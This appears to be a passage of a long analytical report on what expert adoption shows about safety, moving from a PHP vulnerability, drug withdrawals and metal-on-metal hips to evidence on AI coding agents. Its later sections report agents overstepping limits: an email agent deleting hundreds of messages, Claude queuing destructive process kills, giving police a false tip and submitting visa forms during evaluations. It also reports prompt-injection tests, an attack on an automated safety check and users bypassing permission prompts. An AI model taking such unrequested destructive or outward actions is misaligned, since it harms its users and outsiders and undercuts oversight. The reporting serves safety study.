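PHP's own developers had seen signs of the new flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer came across the memory problem in 2024, while fixing a problem found by PHP's first outside audit in years. Nobody could show a working attack, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Raymond's argument covers finding flaws, but in this case the experts also needed the time, money and authority to fix one. *How the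 PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors.

On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them was an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) describes how he found another by turning what the two October flaws had in common into a rule that a program could check. The number of known flaws rose quickly because people were at last looking hard for them, even though PHP was no more dangerous than it had been in September.

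### How much harm followed

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raises the question of whether some of the alarm was excessive. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. One explanation for the limited damage, collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), is that the attack requires several requests to reach the same slot on a server, and on a busy website other visitors' requests get in the way. Many organizations had also taken their sites offline or installed the fixes within hours, so the small number of break-ins partly reflects those precautions.

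A few attackers did succeed. Researchers found signs that one, apparently Chinese and using AI, had taken over 25 servers, including some in a network linked to the US government. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) records 209,276 attempts by 28 October against decoy servers that the company runs to observe attackers. Only two worked, or about one in 100,000. But both came from the same one of the 414 attacking addresses, 88 minutes apart. The average success rate is a poor measure of the danger, because one attacker had a working method and most had none.

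### Adoption attracts attackers

A technology's safety record is a good guide to its future safety only if conditions stay the same, but a technology's success increases the number of people who want to attack it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one computer in 100,000 belonged to somebody willing to attack the others. The internet would then have had 0.002 attackers on average in 1981, when it had about 200 computers, 0.6 in 1988, when it had about 56,000, and 50 in early 1995, when it had about 5 million. Because each attacker could reach every machine on the network, the danger to a single computer would have risen about 25,000-fold between 1981 and 1995, even if its owner changed nothing.

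Popularity also makes each attack more profitable. If developing an attack costs *C*, a technology has *N* users, and the attacker expects to gain *g* from each, then an attacker who wants money will go ahead when:

*N* × *g* > *C*

If exploiting a flaw costs $100,000 and yields an average of $1 per user, it is not worth doing in a product with 10,000 users, so the product will have a clean record whether or not the flaw is there. At 10 million users, exploiting the same flaw yields $10 million. The ten-millionth user therefore cannot rely on the experience of the first 10,000, and by joining she slightly increases the incentive to attack everyone else.

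Some attackers don't want money. Morris didn't, and a spy may attack a single valuable server whatever software it runs. Attacks can also become cheaper to develop while the number of users stays the same. If AI models cut the cost from $100,000 to $5,000, the product with 10,000 users becomes worth attacking. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, so years without an attack on an obscure program are weaker evidence of its safety than they would be if developing an attack still required a rare specialist. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection against AI agents.

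Wide use also attracts defenders. After Heartbleed, Google, Microsoft and other companies pledged several million dollars to support neglected open-source projects, including OpenSSL. OpenAI paid for an audit of PHP. But the money for OpenSSL came only after the failure, and the PHP audit, the first by outsiders in years, had a small budget. According to DevClass' *PHP security audit of critical code reveals flaws, fixed in new release*, it covered only the most critical components.

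### Were the experts wrong to go ahead?

The network's early users could reasonably defend their choice. Public-key cryptography, which SSH depends on, was new in the late 1970s, and encrypting everything would have been slow on the computers of the time. A network that was harder to join might never have spread, and the internet has brought enormous benefits.

Expert users could also repair much of the internet while people were using it. Programmers made the numbers that Bellovin worried about hard to predict. The share of web pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to more than 80% in 2020. Someone whose password is stolen can change it in a minute, whereas an insulation worker in 1964 could do nothing about the fibres already in his lungs. When people can undo most of the harm, it can make sense to adopt a technology before anyone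 knows it is safe.

That defence is weaker for later users who depend on others for repairs. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get the October patch. An administrator who can update her server in an afternoon takes a much smaller risk by using PHP than a shopkeeper whose website nobody has maintained for years.

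## How often does wide professional adoption turn out to be a mistake?

Asbestos and leaded petrol are famous because they did so much harm, and few historians write about products that experts adopted without any trouble. Twenty known disasters could come from a hundred adopted products or from ten thousand, so histories of disasters don't show how often expert adoption goes wrong. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that the editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume of case studies asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. They received none they considered suitable, so every case in the volume was a harm that authorities had failed to prevent.

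Measuring how often adoption goes wrong requires a list of products drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Medicine has such lists because regulators approve each new drug and track it afterwards.

### New drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and public announcements about new risks. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one of these events.

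Of the 123 events, only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were announcements. A boxed warning helps doctors choose which patients should take a drug, and the drug may still be the best one for many patients. The 32% is therefore the share of drugs about which regulators learned something important after approval. If only withdrawn drugs count as mistaken adoptions, the rate was 1.4%, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%.

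Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed by Major Safety Actions* (2017) names the three withdrawn drugs. The painkiller Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm appeared to cause heart problems, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva raised the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. Withdrawal isn't always final, since the FDA let Zelnorm return in 2019 for women under 65.

The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, had a later safety action. Most of these actions were less prominent warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Under their narrower definition, the figure would be at most 12 drugs, or 23%. Two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

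Surprises are common partly because trials are small. According to Scientific American, most trials that decide a drug's approval involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. By the rule of three, even if none of 1,000 patients has a serious reaction, the risk could be as high as 3 in 1,000. Drugs with accelerated approval, which usually rests on indirect signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, had safety events at about twice the rate of other drugs. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, perhaps because the evidence for them was unusually clear.

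Half of the affected drugs had their first safety event within 4.2 years of approval, a quarter within 2.5 years, and a quarter only after 6 years. With this timing, a drug that starts with a 32% chance of a safety event still has a 26% chance after 2.5 years without one, and about an 11% chance after 6 years.

In estimating whether a drug will be withdrawn, the base rate matters more than the experts' choices. Earlier examples started from even odds that a product was safe, which would be far too pessimistic for an approved drug. If 98.6% of approved drugs stay on the market, an expert's adoption with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises that probability to only 99.7%, so most of the reassurance comes from the trials and the regulator.

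A list of drugs that left the market is a misleading guide to how often wide adoption was a mistake. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, found 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, but the FDA withdrew only 78 of them. Manufacturers stopped selling the other 88, often for commercial reasons. The maker of the anaesthetic thiopental discontinued it because American prisons were using it in executions. Bindel and Seifert also note that popular drugs may appear on such lists partly because more people take them, which gives rare harms more chances to appear.

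### Established treatments

Doctors adopt many treatments before anyone has tested them well. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals" in 3,017 trials, or 13%. A medical reversal is a practice already in use that a randomized trial found to be no better than an older or lesser treatment. The review covered 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

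That percentage understates the problem because it includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which by definition could not be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% ended in a reversal. For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. Five percent of the wearers had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others.

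Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals favor surprising results, so it would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of medicine does not work. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. A reversal usually means that a treatment did not help, which is less serious than being dangerous, although a useless treatment with side effects still harms patients.

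Some of the reversals rest on weak evidence too. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found systematic reviews that confirmed 209 of the 396, while the rest had either an inconclusive review or none. One of their examples is a sleeping pill that did no better than a placebo in a trial where 16 people took the pill and 12 took the placebo. Another trial offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. These women had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the difference could have been due to chance, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted the trial as a reversal of screening women in their forties. In 2024 an official American panel recommended screening every two years from 40.

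Doctors have routinely used hundreds of treatments that failed when researchers tested them properly. Wide use was weak evidence that these treatments worked, because many patients recover whatever the doctor does.

### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip is a ball that turns in a socket. Surgeons wanted one that would last longer in young, active patients, and believed a metal ball in a metal socket would resist wear. The ball could also be larger, which was supposed to make it less likely to slip out. By 2009, metal-on-metal hips made up 35% of American hip replacements, according to the University of Bristol's *Latest data confirms high failure rates for metal-on-metal hip replacements* (2012).

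A team that included the inventor of the Birmingham hip reported early on that only one of 440 had needed replacing after an average of 3.3 years. DePuy introduced a rival, the ASR, in 2003. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) explains that European rules let the ASR onto the market quickly, without requiring a clinical trial, because of its "substantial equivalence" to a hip already on sale. In effect, surgeons and patients were relying on another product's record. About 93,000 patients received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

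Australia's national joint replacement registry records each implant and any later operation to replace it. In 2007 the registry reported that the ASR hip implant was failing unusually often. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian figures for the resurfacing version, which preserves more of the patient's bone. In those figures, 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed replacing within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips.

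DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they implanted the ASR hip, and recalled it only in August 2010. Many surgeons had already stopped using it by then. Sales fell after critics presented failure data at conferences from 2008 onwards, and DePuy later gave declining demand as its reason for deciding in 2009 to discontinue the hip. Like British doctors with cigarettes, the surgeons changed their behaviour after somebody else had collected the evidence.

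The problem affected more than one brand. Smith, Dieppe and colleagues analysed 402,051 operations in the registry for England and Wales, including 31,171 with metal-on-metal hips, in *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (2012). Among younger women, 6.1% of metal-on-metal hips with a 46-millimetre ball needed replacing within five years, compared with 1.6% of metal-on-plastic hips with a 28-millimetre ball. Metal-on-metal hips with larger balls failed sooner, though surgeons had hoped they would last longer.

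A single surgeon would have struggled to notice the higher failure rate. If she had given 50 younger women the metal-on-metal hip, she would have expected about three failures in five years instead of one, with a nearly one-in-five chance of seeing one or none. Some patients might also have gone to another surgeon for the second operation. Ashley Blom, one of the researchers, said that most people with metal-on-metal hips had not needed them replaced (Hawkes, 2012, *Study confirms metal-on-metal hips are more likely to fail than other devices*). A surgeon could therefore have had mostly satisfied patients while using an inferior product.

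Registries count repeat operations, so they can miss patients who are in pain but have not had another operation. They also reveal a fault only after many people have received the implant. By 2012, more than 500,000 Americans had metal-on-metal hips. British regulators issued no alert about these hips until April 2010, three years after the Australian warning. Good data are also rare. *Quality of outcome data in total hip arthroplasty*, by Pabinger, Bridgens and colleagues, found that for 44 of 54 hip implants, published studies provided poor evidence or none on how often the implant needed replacing.

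### False alarms

People also make the opposite mistake of fearing something that turns out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that it did not exist. Just four qualified: the artificial sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976 and a feared corn disease in 1971.

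Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 alleged false alarms to be real risks and about another third to be undecided. In most of the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several risks, or removing one risk would have created another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms and that fear of false alarms should not prevent precautions.

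In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier paper on the same 88 cases for labelling uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. For instance, the earlier paper treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proof of causation. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of environmental regulation, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition excludes any scare that regulators did not act on.

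These are serious objections. The standard for declaring a risk unreal is also very high. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, false alarms would rise from 5% of the list to more than a third.

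Moreover, whether a regulator acted is irrelevant to judging adoption. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies then found no such link, and most of the 1998 study's authors withdrew their support. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because no regulator restricted the vaccine. But many British parents refused it, and the doctors who kept recommending it were right. Of the four cases they include, only saccharin was a product in wide use when the alarm began. It caused bladder cancer in rats, through a process that most scientists now think does not occur in humans.

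### Mobile phones

Hansen and Tickner put mobile phones among the undecided cases because the reviews they relied on had little evidence on use beyond ten years. Researchers now have much more. In 2024 Ken Karipidis and colleagues published a review of 63 studies for the World Health Organization. It concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. People who had used one for ten years or more had no higher risk, and neither did those who had spent the most time on calls.

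The certainty is only moderate partly because many of the studies asked cancer patients to remember how much they had used their phones years before. But national cancer records support the conclusion, since brain cancer rates stayed roughly flat while phones went from rare to nearly universal.

The popularity of phones made it easier to find out whether they cause brain cancer, though it was not itself evidence about a harm that develops so slowly. With billions of users, even a modest increase in risk should have produced a visible rise in recorded cases.

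### Planning for surprises

If a hospital adopts ten new drugs similar to those that Downing and colleagues followed, and the drugs' outcomes are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will have a safety event within ten years. The chance that at least one will be withdrawn from the market for safety reasons is only about 13%. These odds don't justify refusing all new drugs, but they are a good reason to record which patients take each one.

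These percentages apply poorly to products that nobody had to test before selling. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so the 222 had already passed a severe selection. Compression stockings and the ASR hip better show what can happen when professionals adopt something without that selection, but neither provides a rate for technology in general. Drug studies also mostly count harm to the patients who took the drug, whereas the harm from leaded petrol fell largely on people who had not chosen it. Unlike a drug, a program may also change every week after people adopt it.

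A low count can also mean that problems went unreported. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) quotes Downing's caution that the study cannot show whether regulators are finding the "right number" of problems. Without a regulator or a registry, the same method would have found no safety events, however dangerous the drugs were. The 1.4% figure is for products that had passed years of testing and were still being monitored. Untested products probably go wrong more often, but nobody can measure how much more often unless someone collects reports.

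## What does expert use of AI agents show so far?

AI agents reached most programmers without anything like the trials a new drug goes through. The evidence about these agents comes from surveys, vendors' logs, a few experiments and accounts of failures. Most of it is less than a year old, and some describes models that their makers have already replaced.

### Use and trust

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about AI agents. The site's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in its 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. In the site's much larger annual survey later in 2026, 66% of respondents who use AI used coding agents.

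These figures are well below the 90% found by JetBrains, which surveyed only professional developers, while the April survey included people in other jobs. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, and that most hear about the survey from Stack Overflow. Developers who now ask an agent their questions have less reason to visit the site. By any of these figures, agents became ordinary working tools in about a year.

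In the April survey, 21% of respondents used neither agents nor any other AI at work, up from 14% in 2025, while the share who planned to start using agents fell from 17% to 4%. The two surveys had different respondents, so the rise in non-users may not be real. A decision not to use a technology can be more informative than a decision to use it, so it would be useful to know how many of the 21% avoided AI for safety reasons.

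Many people who use AI trust it only under certain conditions. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked about 14,300 people how much they trust the output of AI tools and agents. It found that 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk work, and 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trust it for important decisions too, and 12% do not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow describes this as 87% having some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. But the 2026 question offered different answers, and the 87% includes developers who trust only output they can easily verify.

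Between 2024 and 2025, developers' growing use of AI tools was not a sign of growing confidence in them. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%.

Software architects, who design the overall structure of programs, may be an example of people who use agents despite their worries. In the April survey, 52% of them used agents every day, the highest share of any job Stack Overflow listed, yet they were more concerned than most about accuracy and security. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 27 architects, so the ranking may be due to chance.

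### Who holds back

Security staff have been slower to adopt agents for their own work. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes research published in October by Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats. Only 25% of security teams were using agents for defence, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans to try them. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". Teams also worried about data leaks, cost, regulation and the difficulty of auditing what an agent had done.

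Security staff know more about attacks than most programmers do, so their reluctance deserves attention. But Flashpoint asked about a different job from programming. A programmer can test an agent's code before anyone relies on it, whereas an agent that blocks network addresses could cut off a company's customers within seconds. Cost and regulation are also reasons to wait, and they have little to do with danger. The survey is better evidence against giving agents authority over live systems than against using them to write code.

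Most programmers seem to set the same limit on their use of AI, since few of them use it on production systems, but they may be relaxing that limit. In the sessions that Anthropic analysed, the share devoted to deploying, configuring and running software grew from 14% in October 2025 to 21% the following April.

### What experience does to precautions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for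 new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but none of the five main reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting was to prevent harm. The most common were to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users are evidently watching the quality of the work, but the figures don't show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

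The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. Someone who lost important files in her tenth session may have given up, so the experienced users are mostly people the agent has worked well for. And because the agent asked for approval by default, some of the change came from users finding a setting they would have preferred from the start.

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. About half of those who use the agent through a text window had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and many rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

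Developers describe themselves as more cautious than this. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval. The survey and the logs cover different people and products, and a developer who bypasses the checks may still be watching the screen. But where both exist, logs are better evidence than surveys of what precautions experts take.

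### Trust or habit?

Experienced users may have stopped requiring approval because they learned how reliable agents are. They may also have clicked "yes" so often that they stopped reading the requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Agents did improve a great deal, which gave users good reasons to become less cautious. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) dates the change to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents, which had often made mistakes, reliable enough for daily work. Over the following months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, although people were also using the agent for new kinds of work. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions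 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but that shows little by itself about whether they read them, because most commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do read what the agent shows them when they care about the answer.

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, an automated check it built to replace the prompts.

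| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Having the testers review whatever auto mode let through would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

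Given these results, a developer's approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. If developers approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, they are about 1.12 times as likely to approve an ordinary command as a dangerous one (0.97 ÷ 0.864). Late in a long session, the ratio is about 1.02.

The setting was artificial, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells the agent that auto mode makes easier to use. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer on her own computer. But even at three times their rate, people would have caught only about 41% of the dangerous commands. The check's 89% catch rate also means little without its false alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include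 at least one blocked action, so the check clearly lets most work through.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary work. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest tenth.

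In January 2025, these projects' reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of humans'. By June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than humans', so they were not just becoming more lenient overall. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good grounds for trusting agents more, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or repeated good experiences made them less attentive. They favour the third, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained confidence would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely.

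That argument is weaker than it looks, because careful reviewers would also have written fewer comments if the agents had made fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and that the agents received updates during the year. The median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is probably because the queue grew, and it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. Only about half the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. The study establishes that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not whether the change was justified.

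Only the experiment with testers can separate trust from habit, because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous. The testers became strongly habituated within a single session, though agents may also have become more reliable. If a person clicking through prompts catches only about one dangerous command in seven, a developer who turns the prompts off loses little protection. Her decision may be sensible even if she doesn't know how safe the agent is, so an outsider shouldn't take it as evidence that she does.

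### A test inbox and a real one

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. She had it suggest what to archive or delete in a small test inbox and told it to do nothing until she approved. After this had worked for weeks, she used it on her real inbox.

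The agent began deleting her emails. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation. The real inbox contained so much text that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process. She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

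Those weeks provided evidence about how the agent handled small inboxes. The failure required an inbox large enough to make the agent condense its record, so those weeks did not test for it. Yue's only safeguard was also a sentence in that record. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, losing that sentence would not have mattered.

*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post attracted nearly 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of a large technology conference in Barcelona. The post drew this attention because of her job, and a single case can't show how often such accidents happen. But during the weeks when everything worked, anyone counting sophisticated users of OpenClaw would have considered Yue about the best example available. She was an expert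 in alignment, but she did not know how this particular agent handled a long conversation.

### Auto mode in August 2026

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) recounts asking two Anthropic staff members at a conference in July how the company runs Claude Code safely. They answered that "almost every single person" there uses auto mode. Few users could be better informed than Anthropic's employees, but they work for the company that makes the product. Auto mode is also the company's internal default, so even employees who had never considered whether it was safe would be using it.

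On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans a week later. After that change, many people would use auto mode without having chosen it, so their use of it is hardly evidence of what they think of it.

The announcement included several tests besides the one with 1,053 people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against those that got through. Apollo then tried a second set that was new to Anthropic. Across both sets, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also described dangerous actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds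 of processors. Such cases show that auto mode is useful and that a capable agent will sometimes attempt something very destructive even when no one is attacking it.

Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tested three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attacks is probably below about 0.4%. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same result, there were closer to 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

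Auto mode may have contributed little to that result. When Trajectory Labs ran recent Claude models with the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which would be about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attacks. The evaluators had refined their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who practised on a current one might do better.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are unusual by definition, so these rates don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

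A better check can still lead to more harm if people respond by giving agents more to do. In the experiment, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, a far smaller increase.

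Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it could resist attackers. On 27 August, less than two weeks after the default changed, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, worked 80% of the time. The attack was different from classic prompt injection.

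This result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' finding but shows how narrow it was, since the 720 attempts measured only prompt injection. The 80% figure does not estimate the danger in an ordinary session, because Rehberger had searched for a method that works and most users will never face an attacker like him.

Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the internet and no access to passwords or private files, and Willison agreed. A sandbox limits the damage even if both the agent and the automated check make a mistake, so its users need to know much less about how reliable the agent and the check are. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

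### The year's incidents

Most of the failures that became public in 2026 fell into three groups: accidents during ordinary use, attacks or demonstrations of attacks, and misbehaviour while AI companies were testing or using their own models. Calculating a failure rate for each group requires a different denominator.

The sessions in Anthropic's June analysis came from about 235,000 people, and Claude Code users use it for an average of 20 hours a week. At that rate, those people alone would account for 4.7 million hours a week. A few well-known accidents in that much use would suggest that agents are very safe if every accident became known, but most people who lose some files don't write a post that 10 million people see. In its February study, Anthropic judged that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most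 of these were presumably what the user wanted, so the figure shows how often a mistake would have been permanent rather than how often agents made one.

Public lists of incidents can't fill the gap, because they rely on press coverage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in one such list. According to its AI-written summary, the agent "ignored her commands", but Yue herself said it had lost the original instruction, and the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

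Only tests give a reliable count of attempted attacks, and the success rates they find depend heavily on the product and the attacker. In Trajectory Labs' evaluation, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model running in Codex, OpenAI's agent, with Codex's automated check, and 19.03% succeeded when Codex had full access to the computer. OpenAI released a new version of the check shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may already have been out of date. These rates don't measure a user's chance of being harmed by an attack, which also depends on how often attackers try.

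Some of the strangest incidents came from the companies themselves. In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 visa forms through a US government website. In response, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet. OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which Willison (2026, *Lenny's Podcast*) lists among the topics of a November interview.

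Tests often put models in unusual situations on purpose, so they may produce more misbehaviour than ordinary work does. Without the number of test runs, nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents. The harm in them fell on outsiders (the police, a government office and another company), and the adoption figures don't capture harm of that kind.

### Has the "Challenger disaster" happened?

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison predicted that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year. He had in mind Rehberger's argument about the normalization of deviance. He said that many people, including himself, were giving agents almost complete control of their computers and felt a little safer each time nothing went wrong.

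A survey would have counted Willison as a sophisticated user who had adopted agents and relaxed his precautions. He did so while expecting a disaster, presumably because he thought it would happen to somebody else or that what the agents could do was worth the risk. His case is a good reason to ask experts what they believe, when possible, rather than infer it from their behaviour.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the prediction has not clearly come true. Yue's accident was small and involved no attacker. The AI companies' own incidents caused alarm but did not come from outsiders hijacking a programmer's agent, and Rehberger's attack was a demonstration. The prediction also has no threshold for what counts as a disaster. If thieves hijacked an AI tool as one step in a large robbery that also relied on ordinary deception, some people would call it the predicted disaster and others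 would say the tool made little difference.

Willison still treated the question as open in August, when he wrote that he would love to be wrong. By November he had become more optimistic. In the write-up of the interview, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, Rachitsky (2026) mentions that Willison now thinks prompt injection may be solved, which he had previously believed impossible.

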